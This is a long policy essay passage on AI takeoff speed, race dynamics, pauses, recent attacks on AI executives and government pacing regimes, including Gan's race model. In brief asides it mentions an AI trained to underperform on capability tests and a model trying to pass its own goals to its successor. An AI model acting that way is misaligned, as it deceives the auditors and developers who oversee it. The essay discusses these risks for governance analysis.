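In "Leaving the Bomb Project" (1985), Rotblat described his colleagues' reasons for staying on the project. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat published this memory four decades later, so it is weak evidence of Groves's exact words, but it fits a wider pattern of new purposes replacing the original one.

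Defenders of the project can answer that the war with Japan was still killing huge numbers of people. The project's leaders had discussed a Japanese fleet as a possible first target as early as May 1943, so Germany was never their only concern. This may be a good reason to continue, but it is not the reason that had persuaded Rotblat and many others to join. Nobody had to justify continuing to an independent body that could have stopped the work. Security officials allowed Rotblat to leave only if he kept his reasons from his colleagues, who therefore could not consider them. In July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, about 70 scientists signed a petition urging restraint in using the bomb, but it did not reach President Truman before the attack on Hiroshima.

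A national AI project could drift in the same way. If its founders justify it by pointing to a Chinese crash programme, they should write down what evidence would show that no such programme exists, and who would then decide whether the project continues. They should do this at the start, because by the time that evidence arrives, thousands of people may have careers that depend on ignoring it.

### Threats and violence in 2025 and 2026

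According to an FBI affidavit (Villalobos 2026, *Criminal Complaint*), a 20-year-old Texas man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco property of OpenAI's Sam Altman at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. Less than an hour and a half later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. The attacks injured nobody. The affidavit also describes a document police found on him, which advocated killing AI executives and had a section on "our impending extinction".

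State prosecutors charged a Texas man with the attempted murder of Sam Altman and attempted arson, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Federal prosecutors charged him over explosives and an unregistered firearm. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes the US attorney as saying his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials.

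The man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the OpenAI CEO's home pleaded not guilty. His lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), and in July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) quotes an FBI official who had called the attack "planned, targeted and extremely serious". In June, police were also trying to identify a woman who might have helped him, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). These accounts don't establish how much illness, other people or fear of extinction contributed to the attack.

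Five months earlier, OpenAI had told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers had told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. In a press release quoted by Techdirt, he had claimed a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI from building superintelligence. He disappeared on the day of the shelter-in-place order and was still missing in April, so his intentions remain unknown.

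*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that San Francisco police have responded to several other threats against staff of Anthropic and OpenAI. Fear of extinction does not explain all of them. One man who allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic employees had applied for a job there under a false name and accused the company of theft.

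Protesters have also broken the law without violence. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that Wynd Kaufmyn, an organiser with Stop AI, went to jail after locking OpenAI's doors during a protest. An act like this meets the tests much better than a firebombing, because it happens in the open, a locksmith can undo it and a court can judge it. Whether it helps to change policy is a separate question.

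The main campaign groups condemned the April attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the most dangerous AI development, said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that the suspect had posted 34 messages on its public chat server over about two years and had no role in the group. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about an ambiguous one. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

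Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published three days after the attack, argues that unlawful violence could not stop AI even if AI were about to kill everyone. If one executive or researcher disappeared, another would take over, and if one company closed, its competitors would buy its chips. A ban has to apply everywhere, which only governments can arrange. People could learn what would provoke a government to use force, such as the airstrikes he proposed in 2023, and avoid doing it, but they can't predict an attack by a stranger.

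He also says that nonviolent movements succeed more often. In the best-known study, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that about 53% of major nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Most of those campaigns aimed to topple governments or expel occupiers, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. Still, the findings count against the idea that desperate people must turn to violence because it works.

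Critics think the warnings are partly to blame. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that San Francisco's district attorney called for reflection on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing violent extremists with people who want regulation or a pause, and said that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment. PauseAI argues that peaceful groups give frightened people something useful to do, and that more people would act alone if these groups didn't exist.

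A few cases can't show which effect is larger, and one disputed prosecution is weak evidence about the many people who have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody. But anyone who tells the public that extinction may be near can also explain what lawful action would help and why violence would not. This has no downside, and it addresses whether a given act would help, which emergency framing leaves out.

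## Whether acting on the belief makes a fast takeoff more likely

Belief in a fast takeoff could become what the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. The speed of a takeoff depends partly on how much money, computing power and effort people put into AI research, and people who expect a fast takeoff may put in more. Merton's example, in 1948, was a bank run, in which a forecast that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail.

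### Faster, more sudden or less governed

People might call a takeoff fast because of a race, secrecy or a lack of regulation, but only the race changes its speed. Suppose a takeoff would last 24 months if nobody planned for it. A race could shorten it to 12 months. Secrecy could hide the first 21 months, so that superintelligence would seem to arrive three months after the first public news. Or the whole takeoff could happen publicly, but regulators would have no power to intervene because legislators had assumed that laws would come too late and never passed any.

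If companies hide their methods from each other, the takeoff will look more sudden to outsiders, but it may be slower because each company has to rediscover what the others already know.

### Computing power for research

Racing could speed up a takeoff by moving computing power from serving customers to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an illustration in which a company at full speed uses 66% of its computing power to make its AI more capable. A company that is pacing itself uses 20% for this and about half to serve customers.

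Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the pace of software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research computing power to the power 0.45. Raising research's share of computing power from 20% to 66% would give researchers 3.3 times as much. Since 3.3^0.45 is about 1.7, progress by this formula would be about 70% faster with the same staff.

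Tadepalli applies the formula to METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for their experiments. When Tadepalli allows for this, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. This supports the view that computing power matters for speed, though the argument relies on what the company had an incentive to do.

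Kaplan separates the computing power used to train a finished model from the computing power used for research. He writes that better algorithms have contributed most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. But Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find out which ideas work. A race could therefore speed up a takeoff even if the largest training runs stopped growing, and anyone who watched only those runs would miss the speedup.

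Many useful ideas, however, have needed little computing power. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. But Barnett counted only the experiments in published papers, which leave out failed attempts and the secret methods of companies such as Anthropic. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

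There is thus reasonable evidence that more computing power for research speeds up progress, but little agreement on how much. The evidence is weaker that expecting a fast takeoff leads companies to give research more computing power. Nobody has shown that they do so for this reason and not simply because better models sell.

### What outsiders can see and control

Secrecy gives the public less time to debate a development and respond to it. In November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the doubling must plausibly come from AI rather than extra computing power or other resources. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that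 Anthropic had already crossed this threshold, and added that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year.

Whether Cotra is right depends partly on Tadepalli's point about computing power and partly on the evidence Anthropic redacted. Publishing that evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Still, outsiders lacked the evidence insiders had while arguing over a threshold that matters to everyone. This is good evidence that secrecy delays public understanding. Secrecy has plausibly also delayed a government's response, but this is harder to show because officials sometimes hear things before the public does.

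Faster algorithmic progress can also leave governments with less control. Many proposals for controlling AI rely on monitoring large groups of chips, which are hard to hide. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a dangerous system that needs 27,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years, which is a problem for inspectors. At the high end, it would need less than one, which would make inspecting chips nearly useless. A race that speeds up the search for better algorithms weakens inspection sooner, even if every company in it obeys the law.

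### Race talk

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the dangers of talking about a race from those of actually having one. They saw real competition, with companies fighting over a small pool of skilled researchers and China announcing that it wanted to lead the world in AI. But they warned that talk of a race could itself encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, and could make conflict more likely. They also looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the rhetoric and reality of the AI race in a 2026 book chapter, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

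A government that hears its rival talk of winning a race may conclude that it has to compete, and its response then seems to confirm that the race was real. The American half of this loop is well documented. Rendall and colleagues quote a promise by the Trump administration to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, and Mark Zuckerberg's call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A Chinese official might easily read the call to slow rivals as aimed at China.

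The claim that American talk of a race leads China to race has much less support. Americans have talked this way for at least eight years, and if such talk reliably led rivals to race, Rendall and colleagues should have found clearer signs by now that China is racing to build superintelligence. Perhaps Chinese leaders do not take superintelligence seriously, in which case the talk could begin to have this effect once they do.

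### The missile gap

The Cold War shows that a mistaken belief about a rival can feed an arms race. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence analysts thought it might have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, after new satellite photographs, the analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was far ahead.

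The Kennedy administration planned a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. In 1967 Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and then Johnson, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He added that the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a reaction to the American one. By about 1970, ten years after Kennedy had warned of a missile gap, the Soviet Union did have more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

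The belief in a missile gap was only one cause of the buildup. President Eisenhower had doubted that the gap existed but expanded the missile programme anyway, and Congress, the armed forces and their suppliers had their own reasons to want more missiles. The episode is therefore good evidence that such a feedback can happen, but we can't infer much from it about how strong the feedback would be in AI.

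AI looks worse than missiles in two respects. First, satellites could count missiles, but a photograph of a data centre does not show what the chips inside are doing, so a mistaken belief about AI could last longer. Second, an AI system, unlike a missile, can help build its successor, so a race that began by mistake could shorten the takeoff.

### Gan's model of the takeoff

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a quantitative model of how competition might change the length of a takeoff. The modeled takeoff begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research. At full speed, they devote 50% to capabilities and 5% to safety, and the takeoff lasts 18 months, somewhat longer than a fast takeoff in the strict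 sense. Progress speeds up, so the first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

The danger at any moment depends on how capable the AI is and how quickly it is improving. It falls as safety knowledge builds up, and a year of safety work at the normal rate cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would otherwise be. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each stage knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer at that stage.

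Gan adds up the danger over the whole takeoff to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75%. Gan then uses the model to ask how much one more month of delay would have to reduce H for someone to accept the delay.

If the whole industry moves together, the only drawback of waiting is that the rewards come later. Gan puts this loss at 0.25% a month, so a common rule would accept another month whenever it lowered H by at least 0.0025. A lab racing two rivals would require a much larger reduction. By slowing down alone, it removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together, which raises its threshold from 0.25% to 0.75%. It also becomes less likely to win a commercial prize that makes up half of everything at stake. Each month of head start raises a lab's odds against each rival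 by about 7.5%, so waiting a month adds 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%, to the threshold. The total is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

| Who sets the pace | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
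| Three labs with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule with no time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule in the last row amounts to an almost complete halt to capability research. Milder limits do little to lengthen the takeoff, because in the model doubling research computing power makes research only about 1.4 times as fast, and computing power keeps growing whatever the labs do. If T is the length of the takeoff in months and x is the share of computing power that goes to capability research, Gan's formula gives 2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(50%/x). At 50%, T is 18. Cutting the share to 25% raises T only to 22.1. To reach 69 months, the labs have to cut the share to less than an eight-hundredth of the original 50%.

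A lab that slows down alone achieves little. If one lab drops to 0.06%, the other two slow from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement the same rule would bring if it applied to all three labs. If the prize were smaller, a little restraint by one lab would make the others speed up instead.

Complete openness works much better in the model. If every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. The usual argument for secrecy holds the opposite, that openness makes races closer and therefore more dangerous. Gan's result depends on labs having nothing left to gain from speed. He points out that real publications come late, that labs would keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever appeared.

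In the model, the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Its audits could still make labs work harder on safety. If the audits raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54%, even though labs would put the rest into capabilities. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the chance of catastrophe would be 4%.

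### What Gan's numbers can bear

The 18-month takeoff in the table was an input to the model, as was the 75%, so the table is not evidence that competition shortens the takeoff from 69 months to 18. Both inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and then chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. He calls the result an illustrative scenario. His model calculates how strongly the prize would have to reward speed if labs raced this hard for these reasons, and what a common rule would change.

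The prize's role is also somewhat uncertain, because its measured effect depends on what Gan changes first. If he removes only the prize for speed, 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it creates, the prize accounts for only 39% of the difference. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, these figures fall to 69% and 20%. If that chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest makes the labs choose the assumed 50%, because impatience alone would push them past it.

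Some of Gan's side calculations are more useful than his headline result for judging whether a belief can speed up a takeoff. He holds the strength of the contest fixed and varies the length of a full-speed takeoff. Labs facing a 36-month takeoff put 33% of their computing power into capability research, while labs facing a nine-month takeoff put in 95%, the most the model allows. In the shorter takeoff, the same total danger is spread over fewer months, so a lab gains more by hurrying through them.

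The labs in Gan's model always know how long the takeoff will be, but his numbers allow a rough estimate of what would happen if they were wrong. If the true figure were 18 months and every lab believed it was nine, they would put in 95%, and the takeoff would last 14.6 months with an 81% chance of catastrophe. If they believed it was 36 months, it would last about 20. In this model, a mistaken belief about speed changes the takeoff's length by a few months but could not turn a slow takeoff into a fast one.

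Beliefs about how much a lead is worth have a larger effect. If the labs thought a head start was half as decisive as in the main case, they would cut capability research to 8%, the takeoff would last 29 months and the risk would fall to 49%. If they thought it was twice as decisive, they would again hit the limit, and the takeoff would last 14.6 months. Arguing that second place is worth having might therefore slow the race more than arguing about when the takeoff will come.

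These tests probably understate the effect of belief in one way, because computing power in the model always doubles every six months. Investors who expect a fast takeoff may pay for more chips, and a government may pay for even more. The tests may overstate the effect in another way, because labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers and so lose no revenue when they move chips into research. A company with a large business would be more reluctant to do this.

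By the same formula, a central project that pooled the chips of three equal labs and still used half for capability research would shorten the 18 months to roughly 12.5. But a merged project would have no rival at home, so it would have less reason to use that many. Whether it would go faster or slower than three separate companies depends mostly on whether its leaders thought they were racing a foreign country. No country has merged its leading developers, so the link between a merger and takeoff speed is only plausible, and even its direction is unclear.

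### The race without the belief

The strongest objection to this argument is that companies would race even without believing in a fast takeoff. The labs in Gan's model compete for a commercial prize, and although none expects to rule the world, they race hard enough to bring a 75% chance of catastrophe. Companies have always hurried to be first with profitable products, and customers, investors and skilled staff all reward the developer with the best model. If these commercial incentives are enough to explain the race, persuading people not to expect a fast takeoff would change little.

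The belief has also led people such as Dario Amodei to call for slowing down, and some of these calls have led to action. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they allocate their computing power. It includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. Disclosures like these would make a takeoff seem less sudden to people outside the labs.

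Kaplan has also published the history of Anthropic's pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had wanted to base his proposed limits partly on such figures. Kaplan is willing to work on shared measures but sees drawbacks in this one. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could stay within the limit and keep making its AI more capable by using its chips for reinforcement learning instead.

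People who expect a fast takeoff have a reason to race if they think the winner will control the AI, and a reason to stop if they think the winner will lose control of it. It is unclear which view has more influence on what companies do. Company leaders' public statements are a poor guide, because leaders often call for a slower pace while continuing to compete.

### When a pause stores up computing power

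A pause can make the later takeoff faster, because if developers stop working on capabilities while factories keep making chips, research will resume with far more computing power. Gan mentions this effect, and his formula can be used to estimate how large it could be. The table assumes that the labs pause at the start of the takeoff, that their computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that they then resume at full speed.

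| Length of pause | Computing power when research resumes | Length of takeoff after the pause | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 2× | 14.4 months | 20.4 months |
| 12 months | 4× | 11.2 months | 23.2 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 6.5 months | 30.5 months |

A two-year pause would thus delay the end of the takeoff by only about a year. It would also shorten the takeoff from 18 months to six and a half, so people who paused because they feared a fast takeoff would have caused one. To outsiders, the takeoff could also look discontinuous, with a sudden jump after two quiet years.

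During a ban on large training runs, algorithmic ideas may accumulate along with chips. Barnett found that half of the innovations he studied needed very little computing power, which suggests that researchers could keep improving algorithms during the ban. He concludes that limits on computing power would have to be combined with other measures, such as laws, to slow algorithmic progress much. But some improvements only show their value at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one four times as efficient. Researchers limited to small runs might overlook it, or they might try it at a large scale as soon as the ban ended, along with other ideas they had saved.

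This is an objection to careless pauses more than to pausing. In Gan's model, the two-year pause would still reduce the danger, because safety research continues throughout and the labs reach every level of capability knowing more than they otherwise would. Governments would also have two extra years to pass laws and hire inspectors, so the takeoff could be better governed even if it were faster and left them less time to correct mistakes.

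No leading developer has paused for long enough to test any of this, and chips might accumulate more slowly than the table assumes, because companies that could not release better models might earn less and order fewer chips. Dean and Larsen's proposal to move computing power from research to customers would maintain revenue, and so probably chip orders. Those chips can quickly be moved back to research. If an agreement stopped the growth of computing power as well as the research, the takeoff after the pause would again last 18 months.

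## How to prepare without adding to the danger

A pause in AI development can let computing power build up and make a later takeoff faster, and a national project can start the race its founders feared. But a government that does nothing until it has proof of a fast takeoff is betting that the takeoff will be slow. Suppose a regulator needs two years to hire experts, set up secure testing and obtain legal powers, while the takeoff lasts three months. The government then has to begin two years before the takeoff does, without knowing when that is.

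### What cannot wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In this version, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926 and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within 24 hours would have been very different and much riskier.

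In a fast takeoff, people would still think and learn at their old speed while events sped up, as though they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If everything sped up equally, including people, history would take the same course in less time.

Preparing for a fast takeoff involves more than learning to control superintelligence, because some problems will arrive before superintelligence can help with them. For example, a small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and would then control whatever AI came later. Some people who expect a fast takeoff think only control matters, since nothing else will help if developers fail at it, and a controlled superintelligence can solve the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for only some problems, such as drug discovery, where there is little point in spending more on searching by hand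 for drugs that AI may soon find much faster.

Some opportunities will also disappear. AI researchers can now threaten as a group to refuse to work for a company that crosses certain limits, but the threat will have little effect once AI does their work. Rivals can make a deal more easily while neither knows who will win, because the winner will no longer have a reason to share. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them.

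Some proposed preparations could themselves add to the danger. One is for the leading country to build a strong lead so that it can slow down later without falling behind, but a rival can't easily tell whether the lead is meant for caution or domination. Another is to make algorithmic progress sooner, so that less of it remains when AI takes over research. If much more remained than expected, this would mainly bring the danger closer.

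Governments could also prepare for the wrong thing. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point to a 1992 American law on home taping, which personal computers made mostly obsolete almost at once. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a measure in return for a 5% chance that it helps. That trade is reasonable for hiring engineers, whose salaries are the main cost. It is less reasonable for creating legal powers, because a government can misuse a power it never needs.

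### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. They worry more about what people will do with AI than about it escaping control.

Preparing for a superintelligence that escapes control can increase the danger of people misusing AI, and vice versa. To contain a superintelligence, a government would want few developers and central control. To limit the use of AI for terrorism, surveillance and attacks on democracy, Narayanan and Kapoor want to keep power from concentrating, which often means making powerful AI widely available. If the defence depends on letting only three companies build such AI, one stolen model can defeat it.

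Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust any calculation that starts from a probability of catastrophe, which would include the break-even calculation. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of many similar ones, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and estimates of their probability often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions are wrong.

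Narayanan and Kapoor's strategy is resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. Governments would set up early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and hire more technical experts. Narayanan and Kapoor call most of these "no regret" policies. They would also cautiously promote competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

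The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that restricting access to powerful AI delays its spread by a few months at most, because open models are only months behind. A longer delay would require ever stricter controls. The paper favors helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find flaws in their software, and screening orders for synthetic biology materials more carefully. It concedes that governments have neglected this work, which needs money from legislators and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a company.

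Resilience is a good defense against criminals, since a hospital that repairs its software is safer whoever attacks it. It is less convincing as a defense against a fast takeoff, which could be over in a few months, a short delay in ordinary policy. A government that promoted open models and then changed its mind might also be too late, because nobody can recall a model once it is released.

The two sides still agree on a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the team behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of a fast takeoff. Both groups want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They also agree that nobody should let today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous. In the same piece, Narayanan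 and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about concentrated power. They want data centres spread across democratic countries and the best AI available to many parties. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* takes a similar approach for Europe, choosing twenty policies that perform well in all five of its scenarios.

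### Powers with a trigger and an end date

Some preparations involve compulsion, such as a legal power to halt AI research. Developers, citizens and foreign rivals have some reason to fear this power, but its design can reduce their fear.

A law can keep the power inactive until AI development reaches a public threshold. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the point at which AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed threshold, each advance may look too small to justify action. Making the threshold public also lets rivals know what would activate the power, so they have less reason to prepare for a surprise. Until then, the main burden is designing and running the tests.

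A company might cheat by training its AI to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project suggests in *How to pace the US frontier* that auditors could give a model extra training on research tasks to bring out hidden abilities.

The power should belong to someone other than a developer. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* accepts that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) objects that OpenAI's proposal gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would define thresholds, measure AI or set up the bodies that assess it. Without defined thresholds and ways to measure AI, nobody could tell whether it had reached a trigger, and the trigger would be useless.

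Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) divides the work more fully. Under its plan, the government sets binding standards on a fixed cycle, examines developers itself and accredits private verifiers. Companies choose some of their verifiers but must also accept audits that the government assigns, so they can't rely only on friendly verifiers. A judge promptly reviews any emergency order, which in June would have given Anthropic a quick hearing on the order against Fable 5.

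Emergency orders should also expire unless someone other than the official who issued them renews them. A mistaken 30-day order delays a company by a month, but an open-ended one could last until officials admit their mistake. But an order could also lapse during a real danger, so the people who decide on renewals must be able to meet quickly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key vaccine meeting almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it has to give 15 days' notice. An AI board with the same rule would lose a sixth of a three-month takeoff before it met.

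Finally, preparations should be reversible. A government can let research resume after a mistaken pause, but it can't easily separate companies it has merged. Rivals also have less reason to respond drastically to a measure that may soon end.

### A cap on each company's risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways a government could slow development. The group wrote these tentative proposals in less than a week in August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter.

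The simplest option is a temporary halt to AI development, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-lasting rule might require companies to use 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. Publishing discourages cheating, because a company that secretly used the research share to make its AI more capable would have to give the results to its competitors.

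Alternatively, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research until nine months after it finishes training, a far longer wait than Anthropic's 14 days. This rule would have a larger effect in a fast takeoff, so people who doubt that one will happen might accept the rule more readily.

The group prefers a cap on risk, which is the regime it thinks would need the most preparation. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how much risk of existential catastrophe each company will create in a coming period. The government would average their estimates and require every company to stay below a limit.

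The figures the group gives "for the sake of example" include the 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed that Gan later borrowed for his model. In the example, the assessors think the regime could reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The regime would then allow each of three companies to create a risk of roughly 1% a month.

If three companies each run a 1% risk a month, the chance that all of them get through 18 months safely is 0.99^54, or 58%, so the total risk is 42%. If a slower takeoff lasted 30 months and every company used its full allowance, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. To keep it at 40%, each company would have to average about 0.57% a month. A monthly cap therefore needs a limit on total risk as well.

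The 75% and 40% figures are judgements, and the group says it is highly uncertain about both how fast takeoff will be and how hard AI will be to control. This regime would require numerical estimates of risk, but METR's Frontier Risk Report gave none. Even 1% a month is far above the limit in American aviation, where the chance of a catastrophic failure must be below one in a billion per flight hour.

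A cap on risk has an advantage over a cap on computing power because it rewards anything that makes AI safer. A company could keep working if it switched to a safer design, even one that was ten times less efficient. The company would also have a reason to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor. A fixed limit on computing power rewards neither, and most of the extra time it provides comes early in the takeoff, when time is less valuable.

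However, companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Since the estimates depend on judgement, nobody could prove the bias. Rules about computing power apply equally to everyone and are easier to check. The government could limit the damage by keeping such rules as a minimum that no favourable estimate could remove.

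The group also considers whether a slowdown would let China win. It puts the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. The United States could reverse the policy if China were about to overtake it, though resuming at full speed would bring back the danger that justified the slowdown.

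### Revising a secret plan

Suppose a leading lab discovers in March that an unreleased model can do most of its research. The lab is five months ahead of its nearest rival. Its executives draft a plan to hide the discovery, brief only the president, let the model build its successors and then use the result to disable rival projects. They consider themselves careful and their rivals reckless. An adviser proposes these revisions:

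| Draft | Revision | What the lab gives up | What the revision protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the jump | Publish test scores and a safety case, and give outside researchers monitored access | Surprise and perhaps part of its lead | The chance for outsiders to find faults in time |
| Brief only the president | Also brief the regulator and congressional leaders of both parties | Some confidentiality and an exclusive ally | Checks on both the lab and the president |
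| Let the model build successors at once | Wait for outside assessors to examine it | Weeks or months of progress | Time to find a fault before it spreads |
| Disable rival projects | Ask the regulator to use a power that binds every domestic developer | Control over whether and when rivals stop | Rivals' safety, and their reason for restraint |

The lab still keeps its weights and training methods secret. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks leaders of such projects tend to exaggerate the downsides of openness, since the arguments in a safety case would do little to help a rival go faster. The executives may see the risk of a government shutdown as another downside, but that possibility is part of what protects everyone else.

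Briefing only the president would provide a weak check. Kokotajlo expects that a president would lack the expertise to judge the safety case and would hesitate to consult outside experts, because each of them might leak. Briefing congressional leaders too would give a worried employee somewhere to go besides the White House. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes requiring congressional approval before the government uses a model in certain high-risk ways. That requirement could delay a president who had a good reason to hurry.

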